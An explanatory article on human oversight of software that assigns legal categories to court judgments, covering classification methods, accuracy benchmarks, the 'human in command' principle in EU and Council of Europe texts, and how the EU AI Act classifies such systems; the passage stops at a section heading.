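# Human-in-command oversight of automated legal categorisation systems

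## What do automated legal categorisation systems do, and what can go wrong?

Legal categorisation means assigning legal labels to all or part of a legal document, such as a judgment or court filing. A label may name the text's topic, procedure, type of argument or relevance to a question. Courts, legal publishers and law firms now use software for much of this work, and the labels affect which judgments a judge or lawyer finds, and in what order. "Human in command" is the principle that people oversee the whole activity of such a system and decide whether, when and how to use it. In a report for the Council of Europe, *Semantic Categorisation of Judicial Decisions in the Case Law Databases with Recommendations*, Palmirani (2024) applied that principle to databases of court decisions.

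### Why lawyers classify judgments

Courts produce far more decisions than anyone can read. Ukraine's public register alone holds 99.5 million, according to *UA-Legal-Bench* (Ovcharov, 2026). Lawyers have long used categories to find the few that bear on a question. The jurist Giovanni Bassiano drew up the *Arbor actionum*, or "tree of actions", in twelfth-century Bologna to sort the lawsuits available under Justinian's Roman law. Later collections of case law used thematic indexes and thesauruses, followed by CD-ROM databases in the 1980s and online collections from the mid-1990s.

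The most familiar criterion for sorting is subject, such as contract law, tax or family law. Lawyers also sort by legal basis, the provision a case depends on. For example, the test data in *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (2026) link cases of the European Court of Human Rights to ten articles of the European Convention on Human Rights, with an average of 1.7 articles per case.

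Sorting by reasoning means labelling the parts of a judgment by their role. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from the legal publisher Thomson Reuters, includes a test that sorts paragraphs of US appeal court decisions into facts, procedural history, issue, rule, analysis, conclusion and decree. *LAMUS* (2026) compares seven language models on a finer version of the task, which labels individual sentences.

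Systems can also categorise by citation. A citation links two judgments, and a label on the link records what the later court did with the earlier decision. In *Validate Your Authority* (2026), 132 of the 239 links are labelled "distinguished by", which means the later court found the earlier case different enough not to follow it. Another 36 are labelled "criticized by", and 6 are labelled "overruled".

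Relevance is the hardest criterion to define. Palmirani suggests asking whether a decision introduces a new principle, affects society or develops a new line of argument. Thomson Reuters uses a narrower test, rating how well a headnote (a short summary of a point of law) answers a particular search query, on a scale from "directly on point" to "fully unresponsive".

### One judgment, from text to search result

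One example from Chen and colleagues is a US Supreme Court opinion on whether backpay counted as income for tax purposes. Employees had received the money by settling claims under Title VII, the federal ban on discrimination at work.

The opinion enters a database as a file with a few facts attached, such as the court, the date and the case number. Software then prepares the text, and may remove very common words, reduce the others to their dictionary form, keep only certain sections, or cut the text short. Ovcharov (2026), comparing court decisions from five countries in *Multi-Legal-Bench*, gave the models the first 6,000 characters of most decisions, which was 36% of a typical document in one French task. An issue that a court reaches late could be cut off, although when Ovcharov raised the limit to 24,000 characters in two tasks, average accuracy changed by half a point or less.

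The taxonomy is the agreed and usually hierarchical list of categories. The one for the Supreme Court opinion is short, with 13 issue areas that include civil rights, unions and federal taxation. Others are much larger. One widely used dataset of EU legislation uses 4,271 concepts from EuroVoc, the multilingual vocabulary that the EU's Publications Office maintains. Researchers usually work with only part of EuroVoc. For example, the 65,000 EU acts described in *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (2025) have labels from its third level, which has 567 topics. HUDOC, the database of the European Court of Human Rights, also assigns themes to decisions from a controlled list of keywords.

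The backpay opinion gets the label "Federal Taxation", and the database stores that label beside the text. A tax lawyer who filters by taxation will find the opinion, but an employment lawyer who filters by civil rights to find out what a client will keep from a settlement will miss it. A second label would solve the problem if the taxonomy and the labelling instructions allow one.

### Ways of assigning the label

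In manual annotation, legal experts read each judgment and choose its label, but a judgment can fit more than one category. *Automatic explanation of the classification of Spanish legal judgments* (González-González, de Arriba-Pérez and colleagues, 2024) used 96,163 judgments that legal experts had labelled for filing. The experts had added one or two alternative categories to about 40% of them.

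Rule-based labelling matches patterns in the text. For example, a rule might assign "taxation" to any opinion that contains the phrase "gross income". Such rules need few resources and are easy to inspect, but how well they work depends on how uniformly courts write. Ovcharov tested a very simple version that scanned the first 1,500 characters for the name of a category. It correctly identified the form of Dutch decisions (judgment or advisory opinion) 96% of the time, because that word appears near the top of the documents. It correctly identified the subject area of French decisions only 11% of the time, which is worse than assigning every decision to the most common category.

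Artigot Golobardes, Brozzetti and colleagues describe the same difficulty with citations in *Artificial Intelligence, Judicial Decision-Making and Fundamental Rights*. Developers on the ADELE project wrote patterns to extract citations from Italian and Bulgarian judgments. Italian judges sometimes wrote the cited court's name in full, sometimes shortened it and sometimes left it out. The developers therefore had to extend the patterns by trial and error, and incomplete citations remained ambiguous.

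A supervised system learns patterns from a reference set of texts that legal experts have already labelled. González-González and colleagues counted words, pairs of words and short strings of letters in each judgment and trained decision trees on the counts. Each branching point in a tree compares one count with a threshold, so a judgment in which the string "hipotec" (from *hipotecario*, mortgage-related) occurs often enough may end up labelled as contract law. Their most accurate method overall, gradient boosting, combines many small trees, each correcting errors left by the previous ones. It found the experts' main category in 82% to 97% of judgments, depending on the area of law. Semi-supervised systems work similarly but learn from a collection that experts have only partly labelled.

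Unsupervised systems have no reference set. They group texts with similar vocabulary, and someone must then work out what each group is about. *From Punishment to Protection* (2026) applies this method to six decades of US juvenile justice opinions. The software produced 182 topics, too many to interpret one by one, so a language model condensed them into 6 to 14 themes and assigned each topic to one. The legal names of the themes are based on each topic's most characteristic words and a few statistics, because the model never received the opinions themselves.

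A large language model, which produces text in response to written instructions, can label a judgment without being shown any examples. One prompt in *Large-Language Memorization During the Classification of United States Supreme Court Cases* (2025) gave the model the text of a case and a list of categories with one-line definitions, including "None" for cases that fit nowhere. The instructions were to reply with only the category, in at most two words, and to pick the most relevant one if uncertain. Under those instructions the backpay opinion would get a single label, and a later reader could not tell whether civil rights had been a close second.

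### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose a collection holds 1,000 judgments, 100 of which concern data protection. A system labels 120 judgments as data protection, and 80 of those labels are right.

| | Concerns data protection | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System assigns the label | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| System does not assign it | 20 | 860 | 880 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of assigned labels that are right, here 80 / 120 = 0.67. Recall is the share of relevant judgments that the system found, here 80 / 100 = 0.80. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × (precision × recall) / (precision + recall), which here gives 0.73. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower figure, so a system that labelled all 1,000 judgments as data protection would have perfect recall but a precision of 0.10 and an F1 of only 0.18.

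Accuracy, the share of all decisions that the system got right, is a poor measure when a category is rare. The example system scores 94%, but a system that never assigned the label would score 90%. Ovcharov found this problem in a Ukrainian test on predicting case outcomes, where 61% of the claims had succeeded. The model with the highest accuracy, 62%, predicted success almost every time and recognised none of the guilty verdicts. Its macro-F1, which averages the F1 of each category and gives rare ones equal weight, was 23%. Micro-F1, the other common version, pools the decisions for all labels before calculating F1, so large categories have more influence on the score.

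The two kinds of error also affect a lawyer differently. A lawyer who opens the 120 results can discard the 40 wrong ones after glancing at each. But the lawyer won't see the 20 missing judgments, and one of them may be the precedent that decides the case. F1 weights precision and recall equally, so it can hide the more serious error.

### How accurate current models are

In January 2024 Palmirani scored the available techniques from 1 to 5. Large language models scored 4 for accuracy but only 2 for transparency and 2 for explicability. Fixed vocabularies also scored 4 for accuracy, and 5 for both transparency and explicability. The models have changed since then, and test results from 2026 are more exact than these ratings.

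Chen and colleagues tested ten large models, including Thomson Reuters' own, on four classification tasks in August 2026. The tasks covered EU legislation (more than 100 topics), contract clauses (780 section titles), Supreme Court opinions (13 issue areas) and headnotes (11 practice areas). Average scores ranged from 67.8 to 74.2 out of 100, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest. The average combines micro-F1 with accuracy, so it cannot be read directly as the share of correct labels. Size made little difference, since four smaller models scored between 68 and 70. The seven large models with reported bar examination results answered 87% to 96% of those questions correctly, so skill at answering legal questions evidently does not carry over fully to sorting documents into predefined categories.

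Ovcharov's two studies both tested the same seven models on real court decisions. The figures below come from runs without worked examples in the prompt.

| Task | Categories offered | Score for always choosing the most common category | Accuracy of the seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case type, Ukraine | 4 | 25% | 96–97% |
| Court type, Netherlands | 6 | 17% | 82–97% |
| Court type, Poland | 6 | 33% | 52–60% |
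| Subject area, France | 10 | 34% | 56–67% |
| Subject area, Lithuania | 10 | 59% | 53–62% |
| Subject area, Ukraine | 22 | 31% | 44–51% |

Classifying cases by broad type is nearly solved, but classifying them by subject area, which is how lawyers most often search, is not. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised scores on Ukrainian subject areas only to between 49% and 56%. Claude Sonnet 5, a newer model that Ovcharov added later, scored within the range of the other seven models on French subject areas. Subject accuracy was also 12.7 points lower for Dutch appeal decisions than for first-instance ones, so one overall figure can mislead a user who works mainly with appeals.

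Some of the shortfall probably comes from the labels. When González-González and colleagues counted any of the experts' alternative categories as correct, the score for criminal law rose from 82% to 91%, because the software had often chosen a category that an expert also considered defensible. Such "errors" are differences in legal interpretation, so a more capable model will not remove them.

High scores also need careful interpretation. The seven models identified the form of Dutch decisions with 99% to 100% accuracy, but the documents state the form in their text. When Ovcharov replaced the category names with a blank marker, the accuracy of one model, Qwen3 32B, fell from 99.8% to 52.3%, close to chance for two options. Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy barely changed. Copying the heading works well enough for a court that only wants its documents filed by form, but the 99% score is weak evidence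 of how the same software will handle a category that no heading states.

### What can go wrong

The simplest failure is an inaccurate label, but other failures can occur even when each label looks reasonable on its own. Palmirani lists nine risks besides the loss of the legal expert's autonomy. She bases the list on legal and technical reasoning and gives no figures for how often each problem occurs.

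Legal categories can become outdated as the law changes. Palmirani gives the example of stalking, a comparatively new crime. A taxonomy that predates it has no category for the new judgments, so they end up scattered among threats, harassment and assault. Updating the categories can also cause errors, because a system that doesn't account for dates might connect a judgment from 2000 with Brexit. Ovcharov's comparison of nine models provides some measured evidence of drift. All nine were less accurate on decisions from 2025 onwards than on those up to 2023, by 0.3 to 3.0 points. Models whose training ended before 2025 lost no more accuracy than the others, so Ovcharov thinks the drop is more likely to come from a change in the decisions than from models having memorised older cases. The effect is small, but the test covers only a few years.

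Many systems treat frequently cited judgments as important, so they can rank new decisions too low because these have had no time to collect citations. In the two *Schrems* cases, of 2015 and 2020, the EU's Court of Justice struck down successive arrangements for sending personal data to the United States. Few other judgments cite them, Palmirani notes, because they were novel and unusual, and not every citation is supportive. A ranking by citation count would put both cases below routine decisions, and it would count critical citations in a judgment's favour.

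Views can distort a ranking in the same way as citations, and the distortion can grow over time. If newspapers cover one of two equally sound judgments on unfair dismissal, more people open it, so the system ranks it higher, and even more people open it. After a year, the gap between the two reflects the press coverage and the ranking rule, but a lawyer may mistake it for a difference in authority.

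Grouping similar decisions can hide the contrary ones. The "right to be forgotten" lets people ask a search engine to remove links to outdated information about them. A lawyer who opens a judgment that ordered removal might see a list of ten more like it. Judgments that refused removal because the public's interest in the information prevailed use different arguments, so they may be in another group. The lawyer would then advise a client from only one side of the case law, because nothing on the screen shows that the other judgments exist.

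Old prejudices can pass from past labels into new ones. Palmirani names hate speech among the areas where the law has changed. Suppose a court's clerks filed racist abuse under ordinary insult for decades. A supervised system trained on those files will tend to file new cases the same way, even after parliament has created a separate offence. Anyone who then counts hate speech cases in the database will find few and may conclude that hate speech is rare.

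Some decisions are lost because they never get a usable label, which Palmirani calls "silence". An ordinary technical choice can cause this. For the Spanish system, González-González and colleagues left out of training every category with fewer than 50 judgments, because a system learns little from so few examples. One of these was prisoners' rights within administrative law, with 39 judgments. The trained system can never assign that label, so it puts a prisoner's case against the prison authorities under another heading, and a search for the label finds nothing. Catch-all categories have a similar effect. In Ovcharov's French data, the registry had filed 165 decisions under "other" based on their form. Most were in substance ordinary judgments of the country's highest civil and criminal court, and the models almost never reproduced the registry's label.

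The remaining risks on Palmirani's list concern how people use the categories. A results page that sets "less important" decisions in smaller type influences readers before they start reading. Predictions based on past categories are reliable only if the future resembles the past, and the Covid-19 pandemic showed that this assumption can fail for whole areas of law at once. A label from a general-purpose chatbot can also look exactly like one from a court's own registry. Palmirani proposes recording with each label who assigned it, when, and which office was responsible, and treating a machine's label as authoritative only after people with legal expertise have validated it.

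## What does "human in command" mean, and what does it ask of legal AI?

Palmirani proposes validating a machine's label before anyone relies on it, which deals with one output at a time. A court must also decide whether to sort its judgments by machine at all, and for which areas of law. "Human in command" covers both kinds of decision. The phrase comes from general AI policy, where people have used it in more than one sense.

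### From a 2017 opinion to the 2019 guidelines

The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), which advises the EU institutions on behalf of employers, workers and other organised groups, recommended a "human-in-command" approach to artificial intelligence in a 2017 opinion (Polish version: *Sztuczna inteligencja*, 2017). Under this approach, AI development should be responsible, safe and useful, machines should remain machines, and people should be able to keep control of them at all times. The committee adopted the opinion on 31 May 2017 by 159 votes to 3, with 14 abstentions.

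Catelijne Muller, the Dutch member who drafted the opinion as rapporteur, meant more by "control" than an off switch. In the EESC press release *Artificial Intelligence*, she said that people should also command "if, when and how" they use AI, including which tasks they hand over and how transparent the system must be. The opinion itself calls for a decision on which choices people may and may not leave to AI, and when a person should step in.

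Muller, a former lawyer, also linked command to explanation, according to Agence Europe's *EESC says EU has something to say on artificial intelligence*. In Muller's view, people should make high-risk decisions themselves, perhaps with a machine's help, and a machine could make other decisions only if a human could explain the reasons for them. By that standard, a court that can switch off its software but cannot explain the labels is not fully in command.

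The committee also used the phrase when it called for workers to help develop the AI systems they would work alongside, so that the systems would be useful and the workers would keep enough autonomy and control. In a court, those workers would include the judges and clerks who use a case-law database.

In January 2019 the EESC repeated in a position paper (EESC, 2019) that the EU should guarantee a human-in-command approach. The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI was then finishing its ethics guidelines. Muller was also a member of that group, according to the profile *Catelijne Muller* on the OECD's AI website. The group presented the final text on 8 April 2019, after a first draft had drawn more than 500 comments (European Commission, *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, 2019). In *Human-centric artificial intelligence* (2019), adopted that October, the EESC welcomed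 the Commission's use of some principles that the committee had raised first. It did not list them, but human command is a likely candidate.

In 2017, the committee used "human in command" to describe its whole approach to AI, but the guidelines list it as only one of three ways to achieve human oversight. A developer can therefore follow the guidelines by choosing another.

### Three kinds of oversight

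The guidelines' definitions, which the web page *Human Agency and Oversight* reproduces, differ in what people oversee and when they can step in:

- **Human in the loop** means "the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle of the system". The expert group adds that in many cases this is neither possible nor desirable.
- **Human on the loop** means that people can intervene while developers design the system, and can monitor it while it runs.
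- **Human in command** means that people can oversee the system's overall activity, including its broader economic, societal, legal and ethical impact. They can also decide when and how to use it in any particular situation.

The expert group gives three examples of what command can include. People can decide not to use the system in a particular situation, set how much a person working with it can use their own judgement, or ensure that someone can override its decisions.

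In legal categorisation, a decision cycle is usually the assignment of one label. Keeping a person in the loop therefore means someone can check every label. This is realistic for a court that publishes a few hundred judgments a year, but not for the 99.5 million decisions in Ukraine's register. At one minute per decision, checking them all would take about 1.7 million hours, or roughly 1,000 people working for a year.

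Ranking is even harder to supervise this way. The software produces a new order for every search, and only the person searching is there to check it. That person sees the results but usually cannot know what the software ranked far down the list.

### One misfiled judgment under each model

Suppose a prisoner sues the prison authorities for refusing medical treatment, and wins. The court's software has no category for prisoners' rights because its developers, like González-González and colleagues, left out every category with fewer than 50 judgments. The software files the judgment under public health.

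With a human in the loop, a clerk reads the judgment before it enters the database, notices that the proposed label is wrong and rejects it. But if the menu offers only the categories that the software knows, the clerk can do no better than "state liability". If the menu does include prisoners' rights, the clerk can correct the label on this judgment, but the software will make the same mistake with the next one. The safeguard also depends on the clerk reading closely enough to notice the mistake, even when most of that day's other labels were right.

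With a human on the loop, nobody has to check this judgment before publication. Legal experts could have objected to the 50-judgment threshold during design if the developers had told them about it. After launch, staff watch the accuracy figures, which may look fine because test data without a prisoners' rights category cannot show that the software misses it. Staff will probably learn of the problem from a lawyer's complaint or from reading a sample of judgments. They can then have the developers collect more examples and retrain the software, which helps with every later prison case.

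With humans in command, the people responsible for the system can examine its effect on prison law as a whole. They can have the label on this judgment changed. They might stop using the software for claims against prisons and have clerks label those by hand. They might let clerks add their own categories, and treat the software's label as a suggestion throughout administrative law. They can also conclude that the software is unsuitable for any area of law with many small categories, which a clerk checking one label at a time has no authority to decide.

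Command also has a weakness, because a committee of judges that meets four times a year will not hear about one misfiled judgment unless somebody reports it. The committee learns of errors from the clerk's corrections and the monitoring figures, so a court in command still needs some checking of labels and some monitoring. Command adds the authority to decide how much checking and monitoring to do, and to stop using the software if neither is enough.

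### "Under user control" in the 2018 charter

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has a similar principle specifically for justice. Its European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ) adopted five principles for AI in December 2018, four months before the EU guidelines appeared. CEPEJ's *European Ethical Charter on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Judicial Systems* (2019) is meant for public and private bodies that design or deploy tools for processing judicial decisions, so it covers a commercial publisher's database as well as a court's own. The charter is guidance, and CEPEJ asks organisations to review regularly how far they follow it and to account for any principle they have not put into practice.

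CEPEJ's fifth principle, "under user control", aims to "preclude a prescriptive approach" and ensure that users are informed and in control of their choices. AI tools must increase users' autonomy. Judges, lawyers and other justice professionals should be able to review the judicial decisions and data behind a result at any moment. The result should not necessarily bind them, because their case may have features of its own.

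CEPEJ also counts litigants as users. It says they should be told in plain language whether an AI tool's solution is binding, what other options they have and whether AI has already processed their case. They should also have the right to object, so that a court hears the case directly. That right would matter where software sorts incoming appeals, since those cases are still open, but it has little bearing on a label that software attaches to a published judgment after the case has ended.

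For a case-law database, CEPEJ's most important point concerns professionals. A judge who receives ten judgments that software has grouped as similar should be able to open all ten, see what data produced the grouping, and rely on an eleventh that the software left out.

CEPEJ does not object to such databases in themselves, and it lists machine-learning tools for searching case law among the uses to encourage. It does reject giving each judge the content of all other judges' decisions in order to lock that judge's future choices into the mass of "precedents". The same sorted collection could serve either purpose, so whether it is acceptable depends on whether the judge remains free to depart from it.

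The charter puts some choices outside the user's control. CEPEJ prefers tools that are "ethical by design". A footnote explains that this means designers make the ethical choice instead of leaving it to the user. For example, a lawyer searching an anonymised database should not be able to restore the parties' names. Users can influence such choices only by taking part in the design. The charter's third principle suggests that designers draw on judges, prosecutors, lawyers and researchers, and form mixed project teams that work in short cycles.

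CEPEJ's *Assessment Tool for the Operationalisation of the European Ethical Charter* (2023, revised June 2025) turns the charter into 29 questions for court managers and heads of IT to answer before they buy or build a system. It connects two risks with user control. One is misuse, where people apply a system to a purpose its developers didn't train it for. The other is forced use, where a court builds a system into its procedure and makes opting out difficult or impossible.

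The five questions under the heading of user control mostly concern information: whether users can tell that AI is in use, whether its results may be wrong or misleading, and whether users have documentation, general training materials and training for this particular system. None of them covers whether a user can reject a label or search without it.

An earlier question covers whether there is a human alternative and how to opt out, but CEPEJ applies it only to decision support, online dispute resolution, electronic filing and information services, not to document search or the sorting and allocation of cases. A court could therefore give a good answer to every user-control question about a database whose categories nobody can switch off. The tool is stronger on how the categories are created. CEPEJ asks whether legal professionals and ethics experts helped annotate the training data, for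 example with keywords that describe a court decision, and recommends considering an audit if they did not.

### Palmirani's ten-step method

Palmirani's January 2024 report brought the two principles together. It came out of a Council of Europe project, funded by Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, to make judicial decisions more transparent and improve how states apply the European Convention on Human Rights. Palmirani reviews the risks and available techniques, then recommends a way to build a categorisation system.

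The recommendations are not binding. A notice at the front of the report states that the opinions are the author's responsibility and do not necessarily reflect the Council of Europe's official policy. CEPEJ's charter carries a similar notice, but it has more standing than one expert's report because CEPEJ adopted it at a plenary meeting. The recommendations are not law themselves, but Palmirani connects them to binding law, especially Convention 108+, the Council of Europe's data protection treaty.

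The method has ten steps, although the printed numbers stop at nine because the implementation step has none. In order, the people building the system should:

1. Define the legal criteria for the categories, using legal theory, comparative law and specialists in the field, and set up a permanent task force.
2. Anonymise the decisions, so that the system does not reveal hidden connections between cases and the people involved.
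3. Build a legal ontology, which is a formal model of legal terms and the relationships between them, and keep it free of bias.
4. Have legal experts label a reference set, under strict monitoring.
5. Analyse which combination of technologies to adopt, and record the decisions in a technical checklist.
6. Implement the system with the end user involved at every step, following the human-in-command principle.
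7. Test it intensively with different classes of end users, on the same principle.
8. Set up a workflow for adjusting the categorisation periodically, and revise the checklists along with it.
9. Document the whole workflow and the technical procedure.
10. Communicate and visualise the results with warnings and additional information, taking care not to undermine the legal expert's autonomy.

Human command appears by name in steps 6 and 7, and once earlier, in the list of risks. In that list, under "limiting autonomy", Palmirani writes that legal experts should be able to consult a collection of decisions without filters, with an easy-to-use tool. She calls this principle "human-in-command" or "under user control". She adds that for the principle to be effective, the interface must give legal experts enough information about the categorisation to assess it themselves. Step 10 protects the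 same autonomy without using either name.

Palmirani covers all this briefly, with three sentences on the risk and one each on steps 6, 7 and 10. She does not specify which users are to be involved, how many, at what point, or what happens when they object. She mentions an attached checklist for the legal and ethical analysis, but the report's annex contains only screenshots of existing databases and tools.

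Even "at every step" is ambiguous, because the phrase appears in the implementation step and may refer only to the stages of putting the software in place. On that reading, end users become involved after other people have chosen the criteria, labelled the reference set and selected the technology. Steps 1 and 4 do call for legal expertise, but a law professor who defines categories may never use the database or meet a clerk who uses it daily.

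On a broader reading, end users take part in all ten steps, which suits the purpose of the principle better. In the misfiled prison judgment example, the damage came from a threshold that the developers set while preparing the training data. Users who first saw the system at implementation would have found the category already missing. The EESC's 2017 opinion also supports the broader reading, since the committee asked for workers to take part in developing the systems and not only in introducing them.

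### From overseeing a system to reading without filters

Palmirani quotes the expert group's 2019 definition of human command in a footnote, but the principle in the main text is much narrower. The definition covers oversight of a whole system, including its effects on society, while Palmirani's principle covers one legal expert's access to decisions. The change probably comes from equating human command with CEPEJ's "under user control" principle, which was about the individual user from the start.

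Two imaginary courts show why the difference matters. In the first, every judge can turn off the categories and browse the full collection. But the supplier chooses the taxonomy, and the court's five-year contract gives it no right to suspend the service or demand changes. Each judge has the unfiltered access that Palmirani describes, but nobody at the court can decide when and how to use the system.

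In the second court, a committee approves every category and can suspend the software within an hour. The search page shows judges only the 20 decisions the software rates most relevant, and they cannot see the rest. The committee is in command in the 2019 sense, but the individual judge has less autonomy than someone with a printed index.

The narrower meaning was already present in the 2017 opinion, which used "human-in-command" for society's control over AI but also linked it to the individual worker's autonomy and control. In its October 2019 opinion on the guidelines, the EESC again emphasised the individual, writing that people must keep the freedom to decide differently from the AI system. Palmirani's version therefore returns to one of the original meanings and drops the other.

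Muller had used "human in command" to call for new European norms and standards, but Stefano Mallia, president of the EESC's Employers' Group, used it to argue that new legislation was unnecessary. He said that the EU already has a comprehensive legal framework, and that fully enforcing it would ensure that employers follow the principle, according to BIA's *EESC Employers' Group Lodges Counter-Opinion*. Because the phrase can support both positions, it is of little help to a court until someone defines what it requires.

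A lawyer who removes every filter from a register as large as Ukraine's gets a list too long for anyone to read. Unfiltered access is useful only if lawyers can also find documents without relying on the software's labels, such as by searching the full text or following citations.

### Requirements that a court can test

Neither the guidelines nor Palmirani's report sets a minimum standard for human command, but a court could still turn the principle into pass-or-fail requirements for a system. The requirements below combine both meanings, because each of the two imaginary courts would pass a test based on only one meaning.

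| Requirement | Possible test | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Named people can stop the system, in whole or for one area of law. | Switch off categorisation for tax cases for a day. Check that filing and searching continue. | 2019 guidelines: the decision not to use a system |
| Written rules state how much discretion staff have over each type of label. | Pick ten labels at random. Ask the responsible clerks whether they may change each one. | 2019 guidelines: levels of human discretion |
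| An authorised user can override a label, and the correction lasts. | Correct 20 labels, run the software again and count how many corrections survive. | 2019 guidelines: the ability to override |
| Users can reach every decision without relying on the software's labels or ranking. | Take 50 decisions with wrong or missing labels. Ask users to find each one by another route. | Palmirani: consultation without filters |
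| Users can tell which labels a machine assigned, and on what criteria. | Show a results page to users who did not help build the system. Ask them to identify and explain the machine's labels. | CEPEJ's assessment tool, and Palmirani on the interface |
| End users took part at every step. | Check the records of each step for who took part, what they objected to and what changed as a result. | Palmirani: steps 6 and 7 |
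| Somebody regularly reviews the system's wider effects. | Ask for the latest review and for one decision that followed from it. | 2019 guidelines: broader impact |

The numbers in the tests are illustrative, and a large court would need bigger samples. The override test includes a second run because software that relabels the whole collection after each update can erase a clerk's correction without anyone noticing. The first requirement is for named people, partly because of the EESC's October 2019 opinion. The committee doubted that oversight alone would be enough to establish who is responsible when an AI system goes wrong, and wanted rules assigning responsibility to particular people or legal entities.

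## Is human command required by law?

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as "high-risk", though it does not use the phrase "human in command". Most software that only sorts judgments will probably fall outside that class. The Act's duties fall mainly on providers and deployers. A provider develops a system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. A court that builds and runs its own database is both a provider and a deployer.

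### Which justice systems are high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists the uses that make a system high-risk. Point 8(a), as reproduced by SpringLex, covers systems meant to help a judicial authority with "researching and interpreting facts and the law" and with applying the law to a specific set of facts. It also covers systems used on the authority's behalf and similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration. Recital 61, in the Act's explanatory preamble, lists the risks as bias, errors and opacity. According to the recital, AI may support a judge's power to decide, but the final decision "must remain a human-driven activity".

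The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets this wording. A "judicial authority" is mainly a court or judge deciding cases, not a body that manages the courts. Lawyers are excluded because they act for a party. "Researching and interpreting" means more than retrieval. Software that organises documents or runs keyword searches only gives access to the law, but software that suggests precedents from the facts of a case is likely to be high-risk.

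The word "and" in point 8(a) can be read in two ways. Read literally, the point covers only systems that help both with research and with applying the law, so it would exclude a tool that only finds and interprets precedents. The European Commission treats help with either task as enough, because each can matter greatly to an individual decision. The Commission's reading suits the purpose of the rule, but Recital 61 contains the same "and", so a provider could reasonably argue for the literal reading.

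Under the draft guidelines, whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, which human review does not change. A court therefore cannot avoid the duties for high-risk systems by having a clerk confirm every label.

### The exemption for narrow procedural tasks

A system that meets the test in point 8(a) can still be exempt if it does not pose a significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence decisions. The European Commission's *Article 6* page sets out four conditions, and a system needs to meet only one. It must be intended to:

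- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of a human activity that is already complete;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- perform a preparatory task for an assessment.

Recital 53 gives examples close to legal categorisation. It lists sorting incoming documents into categories as a narrow procedural task, and indexing, searching and linking as preparatory tasks.

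Under the European Commission's draft, a system that labels material "useful" or "less useful", or scores or ranks it, does more than a narrow procedural task because its output is a value judgement that can affect the later decision. A system that assigns topic labels will therefore usually qualify for the exemption, but one that scores relevance may not.

A system always loses the exemption if it profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things such as their behaviour or reliability. Software that grouped appeals by how likely each appellant was to reoffend would be high-risk. Grouping the same appeals by offence would not normally be profiling.

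Providers decide for themselves whether a system is exempt. They must document their reasons before putting it on the market or into service, register the system and show the documentation to the authorities on request. The judges and clerks who will use the system have no formal part in that assessment.

### The test applied to four systems

The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, a web page that accompanies the draft guidelines, gives examples similar to all of the systems except the publisher's product.

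| System | Likely result under the draft | What could change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Court tool that sorts incoming filings by type | Exempt | Recommendations on whether a case is admissible |
| Judges' tool that ranks precedents | High-risk if it selects them by analysing the facts of a case | Searching only by keyword or area of law |
| Public case-law database | Exempt, or outside point 8(a) altogether | Legal analysis of a judge's pending case |
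| Publisher's product for lawyers | Outside point 8(a) | Selling it to courts for judicial research |

The European Commission gives the example of a system that reads a new claim, compares it with patterns in earlier case law and assigns a type, such as contract or inheritance. The Commission considers this both a narrow procedural task and a preparatory one. The system loses the exemption if it also recommends whether to admit the case, even if court staff review the recommendation. Purely technical checks, such as whether a form is complete, do not remove the exemption.

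The Commission places software that assigns cases by specialism, workload or holiday schedule outside point 8(a), because it regards such assignment as administration. This exemption does not depend on accuracy. A court tool as unreliable as the models in Ovcharov's test on Ukrainian subject areas could qualify, even though a wrong label might send a claim to a judge with the wrong specialism.

Software that ranks precedents is high-risk, with no exemption available, if it reads the facts of a pending case, finds precedents and suggests how they apply. If it searches by keyword or by a general area of law, such as family maintenance, it is a search engine.

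Many searches fall between the two. A judge might type, "Is backpay from a discrimination settlement taxable income?" That query contains keywords, an area of law and the main facts of the case. The draft does not make clear whether software that ranks precedents in response is analysing facts or only searching. Because intended purpose decides the classification, the answer may depend largely on how the provider describes the product.

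**Public databases.** The European Commission's example is a national database for the public and court staff, with keyword search, natural-language search and summaries of decisions. The Commission counts it as helping to research the law but exempts it because it performs only narrow procedural tasks. Elsewhere, the full draft places advanced search tools in general outside point 8(a). The difference matters because a provider must document and register an exempt system, but not one that falls outside the rule.

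The database example is also hard to reconcile with the limit on ranking. A natural-language search normally ranks its results by relevance, and the European Commission treats ranking as more than a narrow procedural task when the ranked material feeds into a decision. The example probably covers an ordinary public database, but it is less certain to cover one that scores judgments by legal importance, the kind of relevance category that Palmirani discusses.

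A publisher's product for lawyers is outside point 8(a) even if it ranks precedents by the facts of a client's case. If the publisher also sells it to courts for judicial research, or to arbitrators whose awards bind the parties, the product must pass the same test as a tool for judges.

If a court instead buys the lawyers' version and puts it to a high-risk use that the publisher did not intend, then under Article 25 of the Act the court takes on the provider's duties. An amendment in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) obliges the publisher to help with documentation and technical access, unless it clearly specified that its product was not to become a high-risk system.

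Combining functions can also change whether a system is exempt. Software that only groups new claims by recurring facts may be exempt. If it also finds similar past judgments and proposes text for the decision, the European Commission assesses all the functions together and treats the whole system as high-risk. A court that adds features to its database one at a time could therefore end up with a high-risk system without buying one labelled "high-risk".

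All these answers depend partly on draft guidelines that the European Commission published on 19 May 2026, after the Act's deadline of 2 February. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, the consultation ran until 23 July and the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. Even the final version will not be binding. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* notes that only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

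### What the provider must build

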